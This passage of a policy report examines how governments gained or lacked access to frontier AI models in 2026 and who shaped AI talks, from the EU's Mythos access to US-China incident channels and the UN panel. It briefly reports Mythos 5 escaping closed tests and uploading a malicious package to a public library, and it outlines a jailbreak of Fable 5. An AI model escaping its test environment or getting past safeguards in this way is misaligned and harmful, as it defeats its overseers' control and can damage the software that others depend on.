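Their counterparts elsewhere in Europe could not. The Decoder reported in April that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had learned something about how the model worked from talks with Anthropic but could not test it. The European Commission's AI Office was also talking to the company. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 May that her office's analysis had found "significant capabilities" in Mythos, but she confirmed that the talks had not given it access. The analysis must have relied on what Anthropic, Britain or other outsiders had said about the model.

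The Commission wanted its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to test Mythos so that Europe could judge the danger and prepare for it, but Anthropic wanted to limit access to a powerful hacking tool. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, a news report from May, says that the US government had also opposed wider access so far, on security grounds. It quotes Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, who demanded access "on equal terms".

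In May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission, calling for ENISA to get access to the model. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to the hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice. A Commission spokesman said the EU would ensure it had access, if needed, once the AI Act's enforcement powers began in August.

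LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI separately offered the Commission a new model that could also find and exploit software flaws, and began contacting member states about it. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look more helpful than its rival. The offer weakened any argument that such models were too dangerous to share with Brussels. It also gave European testers a comparable model to study, but studying it could not show them how good Mythos was.

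Commission officials were due to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides were still discussing how ENISA would keep the model secure when the US ban began on 12 June. On 1 July, the day after the ban ended, the Commission said that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to the April model.

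It is unclear why Anthropic made its June offer to ENISA. The Next Web points out that the Commission has not said whether the political pressure worked. The offer came two months before the Commission could have demanded the model, so the prospect of those new powers may have influenced the company. But Anthropic was also expanding the whole programme. The Free Press Journal reports that it started with roughly 50 partners and then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. ENISA may have got its offer partly because Anthropic had become more willing to share the model in general.

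| Government | Known access to Mythos in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Worked with Anthropic on testing from the start and used the model in its own departments |
| Britain | Tested it before the April launch and again in May; could not test version 5.1 before its release in September |
| European Union | Offer to ENISA at the end of May; ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September |
| Germany | Talks but no direct access in April; some German organisations joined in June |
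| Canada, Australia, France, Japan, South Korea and India | Some organisations in each country joined in June; no known testing by their governments before then |
| Most others | None |

The organisations that joined in June did so mainly to protect software that many others rely on. A Canadian software company with access can repair its own product, but its access doesn't give Canada's diplomats an independent test of the model. Anthropic also reportedly agreed in May to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. A briefing helps, but the company decides what to include.

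Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, did not think the delay was serious. He told the hearing in May that companies were already using weaker models to repair their software. He may be right about day-to-day security, but this is less reassuring for a negotiator, who needs to know what the strongest model can do before agreeing to rules for it.

### Why Britain got access first

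Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested in the May report that Anthropic wanted the best outside testers, the smallest risk of leaks and the least bureaucracy. Law called the EU AI Office "an unknown quantity", whereas Britain's institute had a proven record.

There is good evidence that Britain's institute is skilled. It had tested models' hacking abilities since 2023 and had its simulated networks ready when Mythos arrived, so Anthropic could expect useful results quickly. But Germany's BSI is an established cybersecurity agency, and it got only talks. Skill is therefore probably a better explanation for why Anthropic preferred Britain's institute to the new AI Office than for why no other foreign government is known to have had access.

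Security was a real concern, since each additional tester could leak the model or its secrets. In June, Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quoted a source who said that the two sides still needed "an appropriate framework guaranteeing secure access". Security concerns explain some of ENISA's wait, but they are a less convincing reason to exclude every other government, because Anthropic was by then willing to trust about 150 more organisations.

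Britain's alliance with Washington must have helped, since the US government opposed wider access. Yet Canada and Australia are also close intelligence partners of the United States and have AI institutes, and neither is known to have tested the model in April. Britain also had a commercial tie to Anthropic. In February 2025, when it renamed its AI institute, it agreed to explore using the company's AI in public services, according to Fortune (2025). A company has reason to stay on good terms with a government that may become a large customer.

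European bureaucracy is the weakest explanation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week. Comparing the two companies is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because months of talks over Mythos may have helped ENISA prepare. Still, EU procedures did not prevent quick access when a company was willing to give it.

The British advantage did not last. In September, Anthropic refused to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a *Financial Times* report described in Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The decision caused concern in the British government. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release the week before. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*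 found no confirmed reason for the refusal. ENISA did not have version 5.1 either, so when it started work on Mythos 5, there was already a newer model it could not examine.

Britain's skill and its alliance with the United States changed little between April and September. They probably helped it get the first model, but they gave it no right to the next one. A government that builds a good testing team should expect better odds of access, but it should still seek a written commitment that covers later versions.

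### The June directive

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both inside and outside the United States. Fable 5 was a related model that Anthropic had released to the public days earlier with stronger safeguards. The company could not check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

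The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said the method was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. By its account, this had turned up a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the discovery more seriously, as a way past the model's safety filters that might help someone carry out a cyberattack. It also reports that Anthropic later got every model it tested to produce the same exploit.

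Few foreign governments could judge who was right. Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch and could compare Anthropic's account with its own results. Other governments had a detailed explanation from Anthropic, which was losing business, and almost nothing from the government that had issued the ban. The directive also barred foreigners who worked in cyber defence, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Its terms also covered the British testers.

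Within a week, more than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries had signed an open letter against the restrictions. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June. Mythos 5 went back first to approved US government organisations and Glasswing members, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with extra filters. Anthropic had accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

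After June, a foreign government that wanted reliable access needed permission from the US government as well as the company. The EU, for example, could ask the US government to agree in advance to let official testers in allied countries keep working during a suspension. Such an exemption would be most useful in the situation that arose in June, when the US government thought a model was dangerous and its allies wanted to know why.

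### Evidence that companies keep back

A government with access to a model still has only part of the information its developer has. On 9 September, Anthropic published its own review of four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. European officials confirmed the next day that ENISA had the model, but the model alone would not have given them the records behind that review.

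The evaluator METR got much closer to Anthropic's internal evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

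Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication, but METR kept the right to say so and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A foreign official can therefore see roughly where the gaps are. But METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

An earlier report by Anthropic shows what a negotiator could miss. The public version, from August, said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A confidential version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the confidential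 version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low. It adds that the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Suppose a treaty imposed extra duties once AI had doubled the pace of a company's progress. A delegation that had read only the public report in August would have thought Anthropic was safely below the threshold, while one with the private version would have known it was close. Even good data would leave room for argument. METR's main measurement in November put the pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but METR got 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Negotiators would have to decide which measurement counts and what happens when the interval includes the threshold,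 and a company that had seen all the data would know which decisions favored it.

Companies do not always hide this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their makers' wishes. Apart from a few removals marked in the report, the companies took out nothing important to its conclusions. More may have been hidden in the November assessment because it dealt with the pace of Anthropic's research, and details of how a company does its research are more useful to rivals than a general account of its risks.

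A government that hires an outside evaluator still depends on AI companies. METR gives technical help to the EU AI Office and works with Britain's institute, but it gets its access from the companies. Anthropic did not pay for the November assessment, but it let METR use its models for free. If a company ended METR's access, the governments METR advises would also lose a source of information.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on such private judgments at all. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. An accountant can check a company's books in private because everyone knows roughly what good accounts look like, but experts in AI need to see one another's evidence to develop such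 standards.

### Staff and lobbying

People also carry knowledge between companies and governments. Britain's institute recruits from AI companies, and OpenAI chose George Osborne, a former British chancellor who knew how ministers make decisions, to lead its talks with the European Commission. Officials who hope to work for a company may avoid annoying it, though such moves don't prove that anyone acted improperly. A government could require waiting periods between jobs and ask testers to declare their financial interests, as the ozone treaty's technology panel does. But if it refused to hire from AI companies altogether, it would struggle to find people who had trained a large model.

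Companies can also influence how much time testers get. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks companies to let US agencies test new models for 30 days before release, but they may refuse. According to Chatham House, some technology companies reportedly lobbied against an earlier version with a longer testing period. This is weak evidence of influence, because Chatham House names no company and does not show that lobbying led to the shorter period.

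A 30-day period is long enough to repeat an existing test. At its median speed, GPT-6 Astra would need about 20 days to finish 11 runs on Britain's Zero Energy network one after another, and testers can save time by doing several at once. But the institute took five months to build that network. If a model had an unexpected ability, the 30 days would probably end before testers had a good way to measure it.

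### Can governments reduce the dependence?

Companies have a reasonable case for some secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that criminals could use some safety information and that other details are commercially sensitive, so Anthropic gives trusted evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key from it in March 2026 and used public AI models at its expense, and that others tried and failed to reach its internal data in May. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. A similar attack on a small agency with weaker security might expose sensitive information.

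The need for secrecy is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason not to show governments more. Chemical weapons inspectors see companies' secrets under strict confidentiality rules, and AI companies could similarly let officials with security clearances read the evidence removed from public reports. Governments would have to protect that evidence and could not quote it in open talks, but their negotiators would at least know whether a counterpart's public claim matched it.

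Legal duties can make access less dependent on companies' goodwill. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 within six weeks of the AI Act's enforcement powers taking effect on 2 August, so the law may have helped. However, the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), and there is no sign that the Commission had to use its new powers.

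Those powers may not cover a model that its maker keeps out of the European market. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* finds it unclear whether the AI Act would apply to such a model even if someone used it to hack systems in Europe. The law also exempts some research and testing before a product goes on sale. The EU may therefore have the least power over models that companies think are too dangerous to release, which are the ones it most needs information about. A European fine also cannot solve the problem that arose in June, when American law forbade Anthropic to give foreigners access.

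Open-weight models are the most practical alternative for a government that has engineers but no agreement with an AI company. Testers can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and study it for as long as they like, and no company or foreign government can switch off their copy. Brookings recommends that middle powers maintain such models as a fallback. The best Chinese open-weight models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, but they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

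Tests on open models can also help a government check some claims about closed ones. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it published details of the weakness that had led to the ban. A foreign testing team could have tried the same exploit on several open models to see whether the ability really was common. Those tests could not have shown the team how well Fable's new filters worked or how capable Anthropic's internal models had become.

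## Who has set the terms in talks between states over AI?

In the AI talks of 2025 and 2026, powerful states mostly set the terms by deciding what to discuss and whom to invite. Technical skill seldom decided the outcome, because few of the texts contained technical duties that a specialist could have improved. The main exception was the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted while companies lobbied them.

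Until then, governments had discussed advanced AI mainly at a series of summits, hosted first by Britain at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and later by South Korea, France and India. These produced declarations and voluntary promises by companies, but no treaty. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. Those two governments had the most experienced AI institutes, so their refusal had little to do with a lack of knowledge.

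### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint text. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

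Specialists from the two countries also met unofficially. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security. It is hard to trace any official text to these meetings, as it is with Pugwash's workshops on chemical weapons.

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the official talks. On 19 May, China announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The United States had issued no similar statement by the time CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in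 September*, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two governments to try to agree on "basic terms, like what defines a frontier AI model". Agreeing on such terms would require people who understood training compute and evaluations.

The talks that followed were less technical. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each government warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. China's official account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the proposal.

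Xi then came to Washington for a summit that ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 26 September, however, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). An American proposal had become a joint commitment in six days, so Washington probably supplied the first outline. China may have changed the details, but neither government has published drafts that would show this.

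Many details were still missing in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Specialists would be most useful in settling such details. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, escaped a closed test and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. If a similar incident occurred, the US government could stay silent if the threshold for an alert were serious damage, but would have to warn Beijing if the threshold were a model getting out of a test, even if nobody had been harmed.

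A government also can't pass on news of an incident it hasn't heard about, and the companies' White House commitment names no public authority to receive reports. A Chinese delegation with good technical advice would therefore ask how soon American companies must tell their own government about an incident, and the Americans would ask the same about Chinese companies.

The United States controlled one part of the agenda. Greer said export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment were not up for discussion, although Stanciuc describes them as the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls further, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

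China accepted this agenda because it lacked the power to make Washington negotiate over chips. It didn't lack technical knowledge, since Chinese companies train some of the world's best models. Washington's leverage from chips may be shrinking. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own chips. He also says Chinese chips are many years behind, but he has a political reason to say that American controls are working.

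The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding about military AI. Bessent described it in three ways in one interview, and each would have a different effect in a treaty:

- If humans must take part in "any military decisions" involving AI, a drone could not choose a minor target by itself.
- If AI must not be autonomous in "major military actions", the drone might be allowed, but humans would have to stay involved throughout a large attack.
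- If a human must be involved before a "major military operation" is launched, AI might run the attack after an officer had approved it.

Delegations would also have to define "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 500 targets is involved in some sense, but has little control. Bessent may have been speaking loosely, and AsiaOne quotes no joint text to show which version the leaders meant.

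The public record does not show whether either side brought AI specialists to the Manhattan meeting. The four officials named work on finance, trade or economic policy, but lower-level teams continued the talks the next day and may have included engineers. If the talks go as planned, both sides will soon need testers. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

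Other countries had no part in these talks. An escaped model could damage computers in Kenya or Chile, yet the two governments have described a channel for warning only each other. Better experts in Kenya's government would not have changed this. A third country would first need to join the talks or get one of the two powers to promise to pass on warnings.

### The United Nations

Every state can take part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that delegates met for two days after months of consultations on several continents. The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, then published an 18-page summary on 8 September.

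Diplomats from two small states, López and Tammsaar, therefore drafted the co-chairs' summary. Such a summary is the chairs' own account of a discussion, so governments do not have to accept each sentence as they would in a treaty. This meant the chairs could identify common ground without requiring concessions from the United States or China. It fits the earlier evidence that small states have more influence over drafting than over binding commitments.

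Governments used the Dialogue to raise their shortage of expertise. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the Dialogue received more than 1,500 submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. But the United States took part only at working level, and the resulting summary cannot oblige it or anyone else to pay for training or share access to models.

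Child protection stood out among the themes the co-chairs recorded. It is hard to tell whether small states made it prominent, because governments of all sizes, charities and companies can support it without agreeing on what a company must do. A duty to protect children from chatbots would require answers to much harder questions, such as how a company checks a user's age and which conversations it must block.

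The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will test delegations more. Its co-chairs are expected to work towards "common understandings", so governments may have to argue over wording. They can draw on the UN's scientific panel for evidence. The session is unlikely to produce a treaty. Magliveras, a professor of international law, notes (2026) that the UN process cannot produce binding rules and that nobody there is discussing a treaty on AI.

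The UN Security Council also took up AI in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed it. The Council's elected members that year included Liberia and Somalia, neither of which is known to have a government AI institute. Their ambassadors would have found it hard to check any technical claim Altman made. That gave him an opportunity to frame the problem, but governments aren't asked to sign anything at a briefing. Showing that a state had deferred to him would require finding an unchecked claim from the briefing in a later resolution or in that state's own negotiating position.

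### Two groups, two founding texts

The United States and China have also each organised partners around their own text. The American group, Pax Silica, began in 2025 and aims to secure supplies of the minerals, chips and energy that AI needs. In June 2026, a wider set of countries signed the US-led AI Opportunity Statement. The next month, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai.

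| | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Statement | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Non-binding declaration | Joint statement | Treaty |
| Countries | About two dozen | 35 | 38 founding members; China had ratified by November 2026 |
| Main promises | Cooperate on supply chains, investment and protecting technology | Support innovation, private investment and joint projects | Share technology, build capacity and coordinate rules and standards |
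| How members decide | No procedure in the text | No procedure in the text | By consensus, or by a two-thirds vote if that fails |
| Ban on joining a rival group | None in the text | None in the text | None reported |

The last row became important in August, when Reuters obtained a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). In it, officials warned them that they could not combine Pax Silica with initiatives whose expectations conflicted with it. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the officials wrote. They did not name China, as The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* points out, but an American official told Reuters that the letter was about China's organisation.

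The letter would in effect add a condition that the members had not signed. The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no rule against joining another group, although an American lawyer could argue that joining China's organisation breaks the members' promise to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". Reuters could not establish when the State Department would send the letter or whether officials would change it first, so the letter is evidence of what Washington wanted but does not show what its partners accepted.

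Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups. The United States celebrated its arrival in Pax Silica in June, and Kazakhstan's minister for AI signed the Chinese agreement in July. Kazakhstan has minerals needed for AI hardware. If Washington made it choose between the two groups, those minerals would help it bargain for an exception far more than a team of model testers would.

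Technical advice could have made more difference to what members received. In the declaration, members say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, but they do not specify which models, how soon, or whether access continues in an emergency. The promise did not protect Japan, South Korea or Australia from the American ban on foreign users in June 2026.

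A specialist could have suggested an exemption for official testers, but any competent diplomat can see that "endeavor" is a weak word. Japan and South Korea also have AI institutes and advanced chip industries, so they probably accepted the vague promise because they valued the alliance or could not get more. The record does not show whether anyone from the members with fewer specialists noticed what was missing.

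The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* has a similar weakness. Its signatories support "pro-growth" regulation and investment in both open and closed models, but they don't commit to evaluating models or reporting incidents. A signatory could still later demand pre-release tests of American models, but US officials could quote the statement and call the demand a barrier to growth. A technical adviser who saw the text in time might have asked for a sentence protecting a government's right to test.

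### How China's organisation could be run

WAICO is the more ambitious project because it will have a budget, a secretariat and power to make decisions. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Carnegie Endowment (2026) said the proposal gave few logistical and administrative details. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a full agreement in Shanghai, among them Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. Eight more signed at the end of the month, including Viet Nam, Togo and Tanzania (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

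Magliveras calls the organisation a project "devised and so far executed by one state, China". China probably did lead the project, but without the earlier drafts, outsiders can't tell which clauses other governments changed. For example, the formula for members' fees follows that of the Universal Postal Union, which has a separate class for the least developed countries. The formula can also take account of what a country can afford. Poorer states may have asked for this, or China may have offered it to attract them.

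The voting rules look generous to small states at first. China would have no veto, and each decision would need consensus or, if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend for a quorum. If all 38 founding members ratified, a quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would carry a decision if all 26 voted.

In the early years, though, a few members could make the decisions, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, two make a quorum, and if one of them abstains, the other can decide alone. China was the first to ratify, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). China and the next two countries to ratify could therefore adopt the financial regulations and rules of procedure before the other 35 had a vote.

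A small government could protect itself by ratifying early or by asking the first members to wait. It would need a lawyer to notice the problem. It would need AI specialists only later, because the organisation is also meant to align members' technical standards. A standard for testing models could favour the methods of the country that drafted it, and a delegation that couldn't run the test would have little basis for its vote.

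Money could also matter more than votes. The organisation may accept contributions from companies and individuals if its council approves and the money does not distort its aims. A large AI company could pay for training courses built around its own models. Officials who took the courses would learn useful skills but might come to depend on that company's tools.

Many signatories may have understood all this and joined anyway. Membership offers poorer countries training and technology, and the agreement lets them leave with a year's notice. If they knowingly accepted Chinese wording in return, they were bargaining rather than deferring to China. The record does not show which happened in Togo or Dominica.

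### The European code, where experts held the pen

The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in four working groups. The AI Act sets general duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and the code gives them a detailed way to show that they comply. Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical ways of reducing risk. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society could comment.

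The drafters published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final code on 10 July 2025. Because the drafts are public, outsiders can see what changed, which they cannot do for Pax Silica or WAICO.

| Version | Risks that companies had to consider in every case |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
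| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four |

The third draft kept large-scale discrimination, but only in a list of further risks that companies could consider. The final code still requires companies to look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they now have more freedom to conclude that discrimination by their models is not a serious risk.

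Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, blamed lobbying for the weaker text. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), they complained that AI companies were invited to special workshops with the drafters, while most other participants had far fewer chances to be heard. Companies did have better access, but that doesn't prove they caused each change. The drafters also had to stay within the Act's definition of systemic risk, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether discrimination fits it.

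Companies didn't get everything they wanted. The final code still requires outside evaluators for the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Those exceptions could become large, since what counts as similar is a matter of judgment. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The US government had also pressed the EU to drop the code. Companies and the US government would have had less reason to object if they had been setting the terms.

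The drafters' knowledge made this possible. When a company said that a test was impractical, Bengio and his colleagues could judge the claim for themselves and offer different wording. They could not make a company sign, but the Act gave companies a reason to, because those that don't sign must find another way to prove that they obey the law. Without the Act, the drafters would have had much less influence.

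Smaller EU countries benefited without each supplying a drafter. Every member state had a seat on the AI Board, which endorsed the code alongside the Commission on 1 August 2025. The published drafts show what changed but not who persuaded the drafters to change it, so we cannot tell from them whether a country such as Malta got a clause it wanted or trusted the experts.

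## Can states without an institute rely on shared expertise?

A government with no AI institute can learn a lot about advanced AI for free. Two international groups of scientists publish reports on it, and a network of government institutes publishes advice on testing. None of these groups will test a new model on request or tell a diplomat whether a draft clause would work. In the ozone talks, countries without atmospheric scientists could rely on outside experts because those experts mostly agreed about the cause of the problem and wanted the same remedy, but AI scientists agree on much less.

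### Are AI scientists an epistemic community?

In Haas's theory, an epistemic community is a network of experts who share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. The *International AI Safety Report* is a good place to look for one. Governments asked for it at the 2023 Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio leads its team of more than 30 writers, which published the second edition in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated experts to review the draft. The United States commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one.

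The contributors easily meet Haas's test of shared values, since they all want governments to understand and manage AI's risks. But almost anyone could agree to that, and agreeing on which risks to prioritize is harder. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, while the 2026 edition leaves these out to focus on risks from the most capable models.

The scientists agree more about the present than the future. They accept that models are improving quickly and that tests before release have become less reliable, but Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue or speed up dramatically by 2030. Two of the report's senior advisers disagree widely about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10–20%. Arvind Narayanan, the other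 adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. They would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict access to powerful models. A government that followed Hinton's advice would probably enter talks with different aims from one that followed Narayanan's.

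Experts are still working out common standards of evidence. The institutes in the network agree on basic principles for evaluations, but the AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that they had not settled how to test a complete AI system, as opposed to the model inside it.

A smaller group of Chinese and Western scientists recommends policies, which the *International AI Safety Report* does not. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have signed joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying or improving themselves without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

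AI scientists as a whole therefore do not form an epistemic community, but the signatories of these statements probably do. Their influence on governments is weaker than that of the ozone community, whose members included senior officials.

Another difficulty for a government that borrows its knowledge is that there are few leading experts. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI and led one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany advised on the *International AI Safety Report* and sit on the UN panel. The panel's report cites the *International AI Safety Report* for several of its main findings. A delegate who finds the same claim in both reports should not treat it as two independent confirmations.

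### How AI differs from ozone, seismology and chemistry

Governments without specialists found it easier to borrow expertise in older fields, where more experts worked outside the industry and their knowledge stayed current for longer.

| Field | Main employers of the experts | What outsiders could not see | How long knowledge lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Universities, public agencies such as NASA, chemical companies | Companies' progress on substitutes | Years |
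| Seismology | Universities and defence institutes | At first, most data on nuclear tests | Decades: the 1978 network design, with revisions, went into the treaty |
| Chemistry | Chemical companies, universities, state laboratories | Process designs and customers' names | Decades: sarin and phosgene are still on the treaty's lists |
| Advanced AI | Mostly AI companies | Training methods, many test results, unreleased models | Months |

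The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. American institutions made 59 of these models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The panel also found that government experts mainly see the test results companies choose to share.

Knowledge about AI also goes out of date quickly. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, if the best model can do half-hour tasks when an annual report comes out, the best model a year later could do tasks that take a person between about 1 hour 40 minutes and four hours.

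The *International AI Safety Report* issued two short updates in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for one report a year, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The UN panel also plans short briefs on urgent subjects. Publishing more often helps reviewers keep up with the field, but they still can't summarise evidence that companies haven't released, and they can't enter company sites as chemical weapons inspectors can enter factories.

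### What the UN panel offers

The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing" regardless of their technological capacity (AP (2026)).

That promises too much, but the panel does give small states a new source to cite. Its members include scientists from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, as well as two from the United States and two from China. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from governments. A diplomat from a country with no AI specialists can therefore quote the panel without appearing to repeat the British or American view. For example, the diplomat could support a clause requiring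 independent tests by citing the panel's finding that companies set their own risk thresholds without outside verification.

The panel produced this first report in three months, through one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Its members broadly agree, but none has to endorse every point, so a negotiating counterpart could argue that a particular finding lacks full support.

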